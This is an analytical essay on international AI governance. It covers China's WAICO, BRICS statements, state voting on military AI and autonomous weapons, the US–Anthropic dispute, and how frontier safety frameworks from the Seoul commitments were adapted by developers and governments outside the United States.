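China has moved from stating principles to founding an institution. It set out its principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37.

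Anna Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that WAICO's members are formally equal, with one vote each in its council. They are to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and they deal only with civilian AI. Sytnik sits on the BRICS expert council of Russia, which has joined WAICO, but she asks whether the organization will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or simply widen China's influence.

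Others also see the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a tool for China. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" with few African members, although ten of the 29 founding states were African. A diplomat from an Asian country told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

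The worry about WAICO is that latecomers will build AI with Chinese models, training and standards, so that China gains from their progress and they come to depend on China. A poor country may consider that a good deal, at least for a while. Nobody accuses WAICO of stopping latecomers from building AI, which is the suspicion about American rules.

So far China has offered fairly little through diplomatic channels. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, which comes to seven or eight a year for each member of the Group of 77. The Brookings participants thought Chinese companies had done more to build capacity by releasing models that anyone can download.

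BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and the UAE, has been more cautious. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role. At their New Delhi summit in September 2026, they referred to that statement and promised to cooperate on access to AI resources, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The summit's declaration does not mention Xi's proposals for an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

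ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes the omission as a sign that India, the UAE and others have not fully embraced China's vision. But by the article's own dates, the leaders released the declaration on a Saturday, the day before Xi presented the open-source plan. Unless Chinese diplomats had circulated the plan beforehand, the others had no chance to reject it. Stronger evidence is that India, the UAE and Egypt, all BRICS members, have not joined WAICO, even though Xi invited them again at the summit.

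### What a signature shows when the text binds nobody

Natorski argues that governments keep the final say over what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and whether anyone carries it out. A government therefore gives up no power by signing. Its signature shows that it was willing to be seen as a supporter and that refusing would have been worse for it than accepting. A government will sign if it believes in the rule, thinks it harmless or wants to stay in the negotiations over the next draft.

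Agreement without a vote shows even less about a state's support. The United States did not oppose the scientific panel in August 2025, and the record of that meeting lists a consensus. In February 2026, the United States called the panel an overreach. Its opinion of the panel had probably not changed much in between.

A text may also gain many supporters because it was changed to suit them. In Seoul, 27 ministers discussed thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi, India gathered more than three times as many supporters for a text that did not mention risk. A norm that has lost most of its content can therefore easily reach Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states.

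Governments reveal more about their position when they usually sign but refuse, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, or when they sponsor a resolution before its success is certain. Joining an organization probably reveals even more, since membership brings meetings, work and often fees. But membership does not place a state in one camp. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and in June 2026 also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, AI and rare earths.

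### India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates

The records of four non-leading states show how rarely these texts separate one government from another.

| Text | India | Brazil | Kenya | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Accepted the G20 version | Adopted | Did not adopt | Did not adopt |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
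| American UN resolution, 2024 | Accepted, not an early sponsor | Early sponsor | Early sponsor | Early sponsor |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Chinese UN resolution, 2024 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Paris, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | Adopted | Adopted | Not a member | Adopted |
| Vote on the UN panel, 2026 | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
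| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO, 2026 | Stayed out | Joined | Joined | Stayed out |

India and the UAE had little trouble accepting Chinese wording in a UN resolution, but held back when China offered an organization based in Shanghai. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and geopolitical alignments may explain India's reluctance, and warns that staying out could leave the country isolated. Dinamalar (2026), a Tamil newspaper, adds that India already belongs to Pax Silica and is building its own AI capacity. Chinese analysts told Deng (2026), in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, that China and India need more political trust before they can work together on AI. The UAE has given no public reason, but it depends on American licences for its advanced chips and has a good deal to lose by annoying Washington.

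Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai classify India, Brazil and the UAE as states that want to shape rules to protect their sovereignty, and most African Union members as states that put development first. On WAICO, though, Brazil sided with Kenya rather than with India and the UAE, so a wish for autonomy evidently does not determine whose organization a government will join.

Kenya and Brazil were early sponsors of the American resolution and founding members of the Chinese organization two years later. Brazil went furthest in joining both sides. *About our work, partnerships and governance* shows that Brazil also belongs to the OECD's partnership on AI, of which India was a founding member.

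## Which states accept principles for military AI

No government opposed the two 2024 UN resolutions on civilian AI, but governments do vote against one another on weapons. They disagree mainly about whether to promise responsible use under the existing laws of war or to negotiate new law that bans some weapons and limits others.

### Promises of responsible use

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. Its endorsers agree that armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and should try to minimise unintended bias and accidents, according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration's measures include legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch off a system that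 behaves unexpectedly, but they do not prohibit any type of weapon.

Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by mid-November 2023, many of them American allies in Europe and Asia. The number had risen to 54 by the endorsers' first meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only a few were African, including Liberia, Malawi and Morocco, and the Dominican Republic was one of very few from Latin America and the Caribbean. China, India, Pakistan and Brazil did not join.

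The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 states endorsed the outcome in The Hague in 2023, and a similar number did so in Seoul in 2024. China endorsed the first text but not the second. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, according to Ariga's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

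More governments signed later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories, of which 31 are European if Türkiye, Cyprus and the South Caucasus are counted as Europe. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). No Caribbean or Gulf state is listed.

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM 2026), the A Coruña text, is mostly practical advice. It recommends that armed forces test their systems, keep audit trails and use AI to support human judgement without replacing it, and that governments share information about their policies "on a voluntary basis". It also warns, much as the frontier companies do, that AI capabilities, perhaps including superintelligence, may advance faster than anyone can check them. It does not mention nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul text stressed human control over their use.

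### Regional demands for binding rules

A week after the first REAIM summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Caribbean Community made a similar call in Port of Spain that September, and a conference of West African states did so in Freetown in April 2024. All three groups wanted legally binding prohibitions and regulations.

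Their demand resembles what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which states would ban weapons entirely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. A government that accepted this approach could no longer decide for itself that a fully autonomous weapon complied with existing law, which the American declaration still allows.

The regional texts illustrate what Acharya calls norm subsidiarity, since the regions with few states on the REAIM and American lists wrote their own demands. They also took those demands to the UN. Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone, which hosted the three meetings, all co-sponsored an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

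Many poorer states want stricter limits on AI weapons than the leading states will accept, which is some evidence against the idea that they see limits on AI mainly as a barrier to catching up. Self-interest could explain their position as well as principle could, because a state that can't build such weapons loses little from a ban and gains some protection from neighbours that can.

### How states voted at the UN

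Austria first brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea have led a broader resolution on military AI since 2024. In 2025 the Assembly also voted on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The names below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for the 2023 committee vote and from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) for the other three votes.

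| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, UAE |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
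| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states |

Few African, Latin American and Caribbean governments are on the lists of endorsers for the American declaration and A Coruña, but they voted for these resolutions in large numbers. So their low rate of endorsement doesn't mean they are indifferent to military AI.

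The resolutions won big majorities partly because they required little of states. In 2025, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. It asked states to finish work on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that campaign for a treaty, called this a modest approach.

In October 2026 the Assembly went further and called for negotiations on rules. The number of states in favour hardly changed, at 163, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The headline of HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* overstates this as 163 states wanting a ban, since a state can vote for negotiations and then argue for very weak rules.

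### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. In September 2025 Brazil spoke there for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. A year later more than 70 states supported this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties then agreed on a text defining these weapons.

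At the convention's review conference that November, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a treaty, but the proposal failed. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that accord may be non-binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

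Russia led the opposition. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, says diplomats accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. The United States wanted the next round of work to last five years instead of two, according to HeadTopics. It rejects binding rules in principle and would rather let each state impose its own controls.

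Antena 3 also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the military powers that preferred a non-binding deal. Yet France and Germany had been among fifty states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also relays the Guardian. The German foreign ministry's statement probably explains the discrepancy. The ministry said Germany would join negotiations on a binding protocol if everyone could agree to one, but did not rule out supporting something else.

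Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can veto a decision, but other states cannot. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of non-members. Egypt had supported the Austrian resolution in 2023, when the Egyptian representative said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill.

The majority could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would probably lack the states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical, because several of the countries that refuse to negotiate build the weapons it would cover.

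### India, Pakistan, Brazil and South Korea

On civilian principles, the records of non-leading states look much alike. On military AI they differ.

| | India | Pakistan | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American declaration | Stayed out | Stayed out | Stayed out | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Autonomous weapons vote, 2023 | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
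| Autonomous weapons vote, 2025 | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | Co-sponsor | In favour or absent |
| A binding treaty | Opposes negotiations, according to campaigners | Called for a ban in 2013 | Proposes negotiations | Prefers a non-binding deal |

India has argued that the Geneva convention is the right forum for autonomous weapons and that a parallel process in the General Assembly would divide the work. This may be a sincere view about procedure, but it also suits India, which has a veto in Geneva and none in the Assembly. Lex International, which funds campaigning for a treaty, lists India, the United States, Russia and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. Between 2023 and 2025, India made at least a small change by dropping its open opposition to the Austrian resolution.

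Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban that also bound India, its stronger neighbour with a larger technology industry, would help Pakistan. Pakistan also signed the voluntary text at A Coruña.

Brazil wants binding rules but signed neither set of voluntary principles. This is harder to explain, because Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama also proposed treaty negotiations and still signed at A Coruña. Brazil may think that voluntary principles distract from a treaty.

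South Korea helped found REAIM and endorsed the American declaration, but it resists a binding treaty. Distrust of those who write military AI rules can't explain this resistance, because South Korea helps write them. With North Korea across the border, it has an obvious reason to want autonomous weapons available, though this is an inference from its situation.

### Distrust of the authors or a wish to keep options open

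A government that abstains because it distrusts a text's authors would probably accept similar wording from someone else. A government that abstains to keep its own military options open would probably accept or reject wording based on whether it would limit its weapons, regardless of who wrote it.

China offers the best evidence that distrust of Washington affects which texts states accept. In February 2023 it endorsed the Dutch and South Korean text in The Hague, but it never endorsed the declaration that the United States launched at the same summit. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* drew the same conclusion from China's signature at Bletchley. But distrust explains less well why China has since declined the texts from Seoul and A Coruña and abstained on Austria's resolution.

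Russia, Israel and the United States opposed Austria's resolution, even though Austria is a small neutral country with no lead in military AI to protect. Britain and France neither opposed the general resolution on military AI nor abstained on it, but on the same day they voted against the one demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Six of the nine states that opposed the nuclear resolution have nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own). These votes fit a wish to keep options open much better than they fit distrust.

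Türkiye's record also matches the ladder argument's prediction that states near a line will object more than those far below it. Türkiye exports armed drones. It signed the voluntary principles at A Coruña, abstained on the Austrian resolution in 2023 and 2025, and preferred a non-binding deal in Geneva.

Using AI in a current war doesn't seem to stop a state from endorsing voluntary principles. Ukraine signed at A Coruña while still at war. DailyAI attributed Ukraine's and Israel's absence from the American declaration to their use of AI in war, but the declaration had 31 endorsing states at the time and more were still joining.

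Some votes fit neither explanation. Burundi opposed all three resolutions in December 2025, and Mali and Niger voted with Russia in 2023. None of the three is known for building autonomous weapons. Mali and Niger had military governments with close ties to Moscow, so they may simply have followed a partner. Ariga reports that uncertainty about relations with the United States or China made some governments hesitate to endorse the A Coruña text. That uncertainty could also explain why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which endorsed the American declaration, are missing from Spain's list. They rely on American protection against Russia, and by 2026 the United States no longer backed the REAIM process. But they may equally want the freedom to build weapons for their own defence.

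Votes on single paragraphs, together with the reasons governments gave for them, would be the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. In 2023 the committee took eleven such votes on the Austrian text, and Russia's delegate listed the paragraphs he would oppose, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. A researcher could compare votes on the same clause, such as one on human control, in texts drafted by different states. If India rejected the clause in an American text but accepted it in an Austrian one, distrust would be the better explanation. If it rejected both, it would more likely be protecting its options.

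Governments do not always give their real reasons in public, so the amendments they proposed in closed sessions would be even better evidence. Weapons purchases would also help, because a state that refuses limits on a weapon it is about to buy has a fairly clear motive.

### "Military AI dominance" and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States did not oppose the Austrian resolution in 2023, but it did two years later. In 2026 its defence department adopted an AI strategy that is hard to reconcile with the declaration the country had asked other states to endorse. Ariga quotes the strategy's aim of "military AI dominance" and its slogan that "speed wins". The strategy directs the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of public release, which it calls "AI model parity", meaning parity between soldiers and commercial customers. According to the strategy, "the risks of not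 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The declaration's endorsers promised to consider risks carefully and take steps to minimise accidents. A military could in theory do both within 30 days, but Ariga reports that the strategy puts speed ahead of traditional oversight and certification.

The American shift also allows a rough test of hegemonic socialization, because states that had signed only to please Washington now had little reason to keep signing. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada signed at A Coruña without the United States, which suggests that they value the principles for other reasons. The number of endorsers fell from more than 60 to 45, which suggests that some states had signed only to please Washington, although several may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the United States.

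In February 2026 the US government also came into conflict with Anthropic. It wanted the company to allow its models for "every lawful purpose in defence", according to Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026). Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then cut ties with it and designated it a supply-chain risk. Ariga writes that American forces nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude during strikes on Iran. This use would not necessarily have violated either safeguard, since people may still have decided on each strike.

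These limits govern what customers may do with a model and are separate from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, but the dispute could still affect how other states read the company's rules. A company that loses its government's business over a safeguard is setting at least some of its rules independently of American policy. But the surveillance limit covered only domestic surveillance, so it did not protect people in Kenya or Brazil from American intelligence agencies. The government's response also showed how much pressure a company may face if it tries to keep such promises.

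Global Partners Digital, a civil society group, argued from the dispute that governments should agree on red lines, so that limits on dangerous uses would not depend on a clash between one company and one government. Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, drew a lesson for American allies by comparing military AI to the F-35 fighter, which they own but can't keep combat-ready without American software and logistics. Allies that adopt American AI could likewise end up using systems that have not passed the safeguards they publicly support.

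Neither author speaks for a government. Ariga suggests that allies use Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, to make joint projects conditional on audits, adversarial testing and incident reports. The Netherlands makes advanced chip-making equipment and South Korea has a large chip industry, so both have supplies they could withhold, but they would have to be willing to withhold them from the United States, which guarantees their security.

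## What happens when developers' frameworks are copied or rewritten elsewhere

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, a largely American idea about civilian AI. They included companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. What the signatories have done since then shows how well foreign companies adopt a private rule after agreeing to it.

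### What the companies promised in Seoul

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to explain publicly how it would measure the risks of its most capable models, and at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy" it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies were due to publish these frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

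The companies were to take advice from trusted outsiders, "including home governments as appropriate", when setting their thresholds. Nine of the sixteen were American, if Google DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. None was based in Kenya or Vietnam, so the clause on home governments did not cover their governments.

Four more companies, two of them Chinese, signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twenty are based outside the United States, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows their status at that time.

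| Country | Had published | Had not published |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| China | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| France | None | Mistral |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung, except for AI that runs on its devices |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

Three of the nine foreign signatories had published the safety frameworks they promised, compared with nine of the eleven American ones. Some of the rest may have thought a framework premature, because a company well behind the frontier has few dangerous capabilities to test for. G42 and Magic, an American start-up, were also behind the frontier, but they published frameworks that postponed the most thorough tests until their models came close to it.

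### Four frameworks side by side

The table below compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy with three frameworks from outside the United States. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but it is close in date to the others. No Chinese signatory had published a framework by the end of 2025, so the Chinese example comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that did not sign in Seoul.

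| | Anthropic, May 2025 | G42, February 2025 | Naver, June 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Biological threats and cyberattacks, with autonomy and manipulation as possible additions | Loss of control; misuse, for instance for biochemical weapons | Seven areas, including cyberattacks, persuasion and uncontrolled AI research |
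| Thresholds | Significant help with weapons for someone with an undergraduate science degree | Help with a biological weapon for someone with only introductory biology | No capability threshold; a special class for the most capable systems | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk |
| Tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Benchmarks first, then deeper tests if these cannot rule out a danger | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | The laboratory's own tests of leading models |
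| Outside review | A yearly check of procedure; notice to the US government about riskier models | A yearly external review of the framework | Internal bodies, ending with the board | Further work with external partners planned |
| Conditions for stopping | Pause training if security is inadequate; withdraw a model if stopgaps fail | Restrict release if safeguards fall short; pause development if security does | No release without effective safeguards; no rule on halting development | Suspend development, release or both past a red line |

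Naver's test schedule recognisably comes from Google DeepMind's first framework. Google DeepMind published that framework on 17 May 2024 and aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency, and after every three months of fine-tuning. NAVER (2024) appeared a month later with the same two numbers, but it applied the sixfold threshold to performance and treated computing power as one indicator of performance. This version is much harder to use, because a model that answers 20 percent of a test's questions correctly can improve at most fivefold and so could never trigger the rule on that test.

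G42 also changed the tests. If one of its models scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is too. This saves a smaller company a lot of expensive testing, but it also lets G42's judgement rest on tests that another company ran and on benchmarks that may miss dangers in other languages. G42 sensibly added that models built for Arabic or Hindi may be tested in those languages, which partly addresses the language gap.

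G42's framework is now stricter about pausing development than the Anthropic policy it resembles. G42 wrote that it must pause development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, and it did not make this depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had a similar rule but replaced it with a conditional one in February 2026.

Six of the nine American frameworks that METR lists cover automated AI research, but none of the three foreign ones does. Biological weapons appear in G42's and Naver's frameworks as well as in most of the American ones. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about short causal chains predicts this difference, but distance from the frontier may explain it better. A company that does not expect to automate its research soon has little reason to write a rule about it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which works much closer to the frontier, did include AI research.

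Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, went furthest in changing the purpose of a framework. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and has no capability thresholds. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had hinted at this approach in Seoul, when he said that companies should prioritise the risks most likely to cause problems. Nvidia, an American company, also includes discrimination in its framework, so Cohere's choice of risks can't be explained only as a foreign company's objection to an American list.

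Even a faithful copy of a developer's framework would not guarantee much safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median of about 18 percent.

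### Naver's second version

On 7 July 2026, Naver replaced its framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which has chapters on a risk taxonomy, an impact assessment matrix and communication with users. According to Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, the company now manages the safety of whole services, which may combine several models, whereas it previously concentrated on single models. It judges these services by their context as well as their performance.

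Edaily links the change to Naver's plan to build AI into its search, shopping and other services, and to South Korea's AI Basic Act. This looks like localization in Acharya's sense, because Naver kept the idea of a published framework and fitted it to its own business and South Korean law. The new version may protect Korean shoppers better than the 2024 version did, but it is further from the original purpose of deciding whether a very capable model should exist.

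### The Chinese versions

Shanghai AI Laboratory borrowed openly from other developers' frameworks. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 paper that set out its approach, is named for the idea that capability and safety should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees. The paper proposes a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds, intended "to complement and extend" existing policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line need only basic tests, while those above it need stronger safeguards before they come near a red line.

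Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the scheme to existing models. None crossed a red line or the yellow lines for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Three months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, so the Chinese scheme was broader than OpenAI's in this respect.

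The laboratory's scheme does not bind Chinese companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on adversarial testing, data security and transparency, but these had no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt a model. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades. The report qualified these grades by noting that its criteria favour self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI by law. A Chinese company that has to pass a government safety assessment before releasing a chatbot has less need to publish rules for itself.

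Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, came closer to a framework in November 2026, when three of its staff worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers models whose weights anyone can download, whereas the American frameworks depend heavily on keeping weights secret. METR points out that safeguards on a model's use work only while the developer holds the weights. A developer that releases them cannot take them back, so it has to address the risks before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the framework as researchers from two organisations, however, and the contribution of three employees does not make it company policy.

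### India, Southeast Asia and Africa

Governments and regional organisations borrowed much less from the companies' frameworks. Their guides mostly cover how people build and use all kinds of AI systems, and seldom include a threshold at which a developer must stop.

A committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran drafted the AI governance guidelines that India's IT ministry released in November 2025. The committee listed loss of control among the risks, alongside deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security, and gave a national AI safety institute a role in testing. It preferred voluntary measures and existing laws to a new AI law. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and it wanted India to assess risks from evidence of harm in India. This would work well for biased lending software but badly for a model that helps someone make a pathogen,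 because the evidence would come too late.

The four main parts of the AI guide that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, on internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication with stakeholders, follow the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. ASEAN's 2025 guide to generative AI also follows a Singaporean text. American companies had some influence too, since ASEAN officials sent Meta, IBM and Google a draft of the first guide for comment. Companies with much to sell in the region could therefore ask for lighter rules there while writing stricter ones for themselves at home.

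The African Union's strategy is closer to the European Union's AI Act than to any company's framework, and it sets no capability threshold. One reason is that a threshold for frontier models would currently apply to no African developer, and the African Union could hardly enforce it against American developers.

China's government has come closer to the companies' concerns in a framework of its own. A national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of control and the danger that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It grades risk by a system's intelligence, how widely it is used and where, so a modest model in a power station may need more care than a powerful one in a game.

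### Who wrote the proposal for a global framework

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* proposes a UN-centred system of AI safety. It was produced by the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It is not a UN document or a joint statement by developing countries, although its title might suggest one or the other. The title page is dated November 2025, but the paper began to circulate as a preprint in November 2026.

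Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and people from Brazil, Sri Lanka, Russia, Britain, Germany and an Arab technology organisation. But everyone in the writing group works for the conference or for a research institution in Beijing. The report is therefore good evidence of what an influential group of Chinese researchers wants, but not of what other countries want.

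The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the need for AI safety rules as universal, arguing that AI's dangers cross borders and that no country can control them alone or escape them. It also accuses unnamed states of using export controls as an instrument of strategic advantage, and says these controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made cooperation harder. To show that the danger is growing, it cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on news reports, so they partly measure how much journalists write about AI.

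Zeng welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and said that companies' thresholds should be "interoperable", so that a safeguard in one country would also protect people in others. This is compatible with his support for a UN-centred system, since he seems to object less to the thresholds themselves than to leaving companies in charge of them.

### Institutes and networks for testing

A government depends less on a company's redacted report if it can test models itself. In November 2024 the United States brought together an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint tests, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Members found that the safeguards were, on the whole, slightly weaker in languages other than English.

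The choice of open-weight models shows that such institutes are limited in what they can test. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's permission. Britain's institute has had more of this access than most.

India has its own institute, built around universities and research centres. China set up an association in 2025 as its counterpart to the foreign institutes, and ASEAN's leaders agreed that October to create a regional safety network. Many other developing countries are unlikely to have an institute soon, as Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said when she launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026.

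Aneja's group founded the network with the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. They are civil society and research organisations, so the network has no power to inspect anything. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its first five projects: tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women, advice on public procurement, better evaluation methods, and checks on AI tools for health workers.

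None of these projects concerns a model that might escape human control. Speakers at the launch described dangers that a company's framework can easily miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken. In some local languages the phrase translates literally as "thrown away water", so a system might miss the emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said a farming assistant with a male voice could lead to violence against women who use it in places where men already suspect or control them.

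While Anthropic and OpenAI mainly ask what a very capable model could do or enable someone to do, the network's safety programme starts with how an ordinary model affects the people who rely on it. A health ministry in Malawi needs to know that now, whatever happens at the frontier.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the network "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only member from the Global South among the international safety institutes, and that the "global north" of AI consisted of two countries and a few companies. Ravindran, who also heads the centre in Madras, worried instead that so many networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and at the UN, that they might compete when they should divide the work.

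India also used the New Delhi summit to obtain new promises from frontier companies. Abhishek Singh of the government's AI mission said the developers had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models perform in many languages. The companies had promised in Seoul to stop if a risk became intolerable, while India asked them for information and better service. This suggests that India thought it could get these things, and perhaps that it wanted them most.

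### Do private rules cross borders more easily than state rules?

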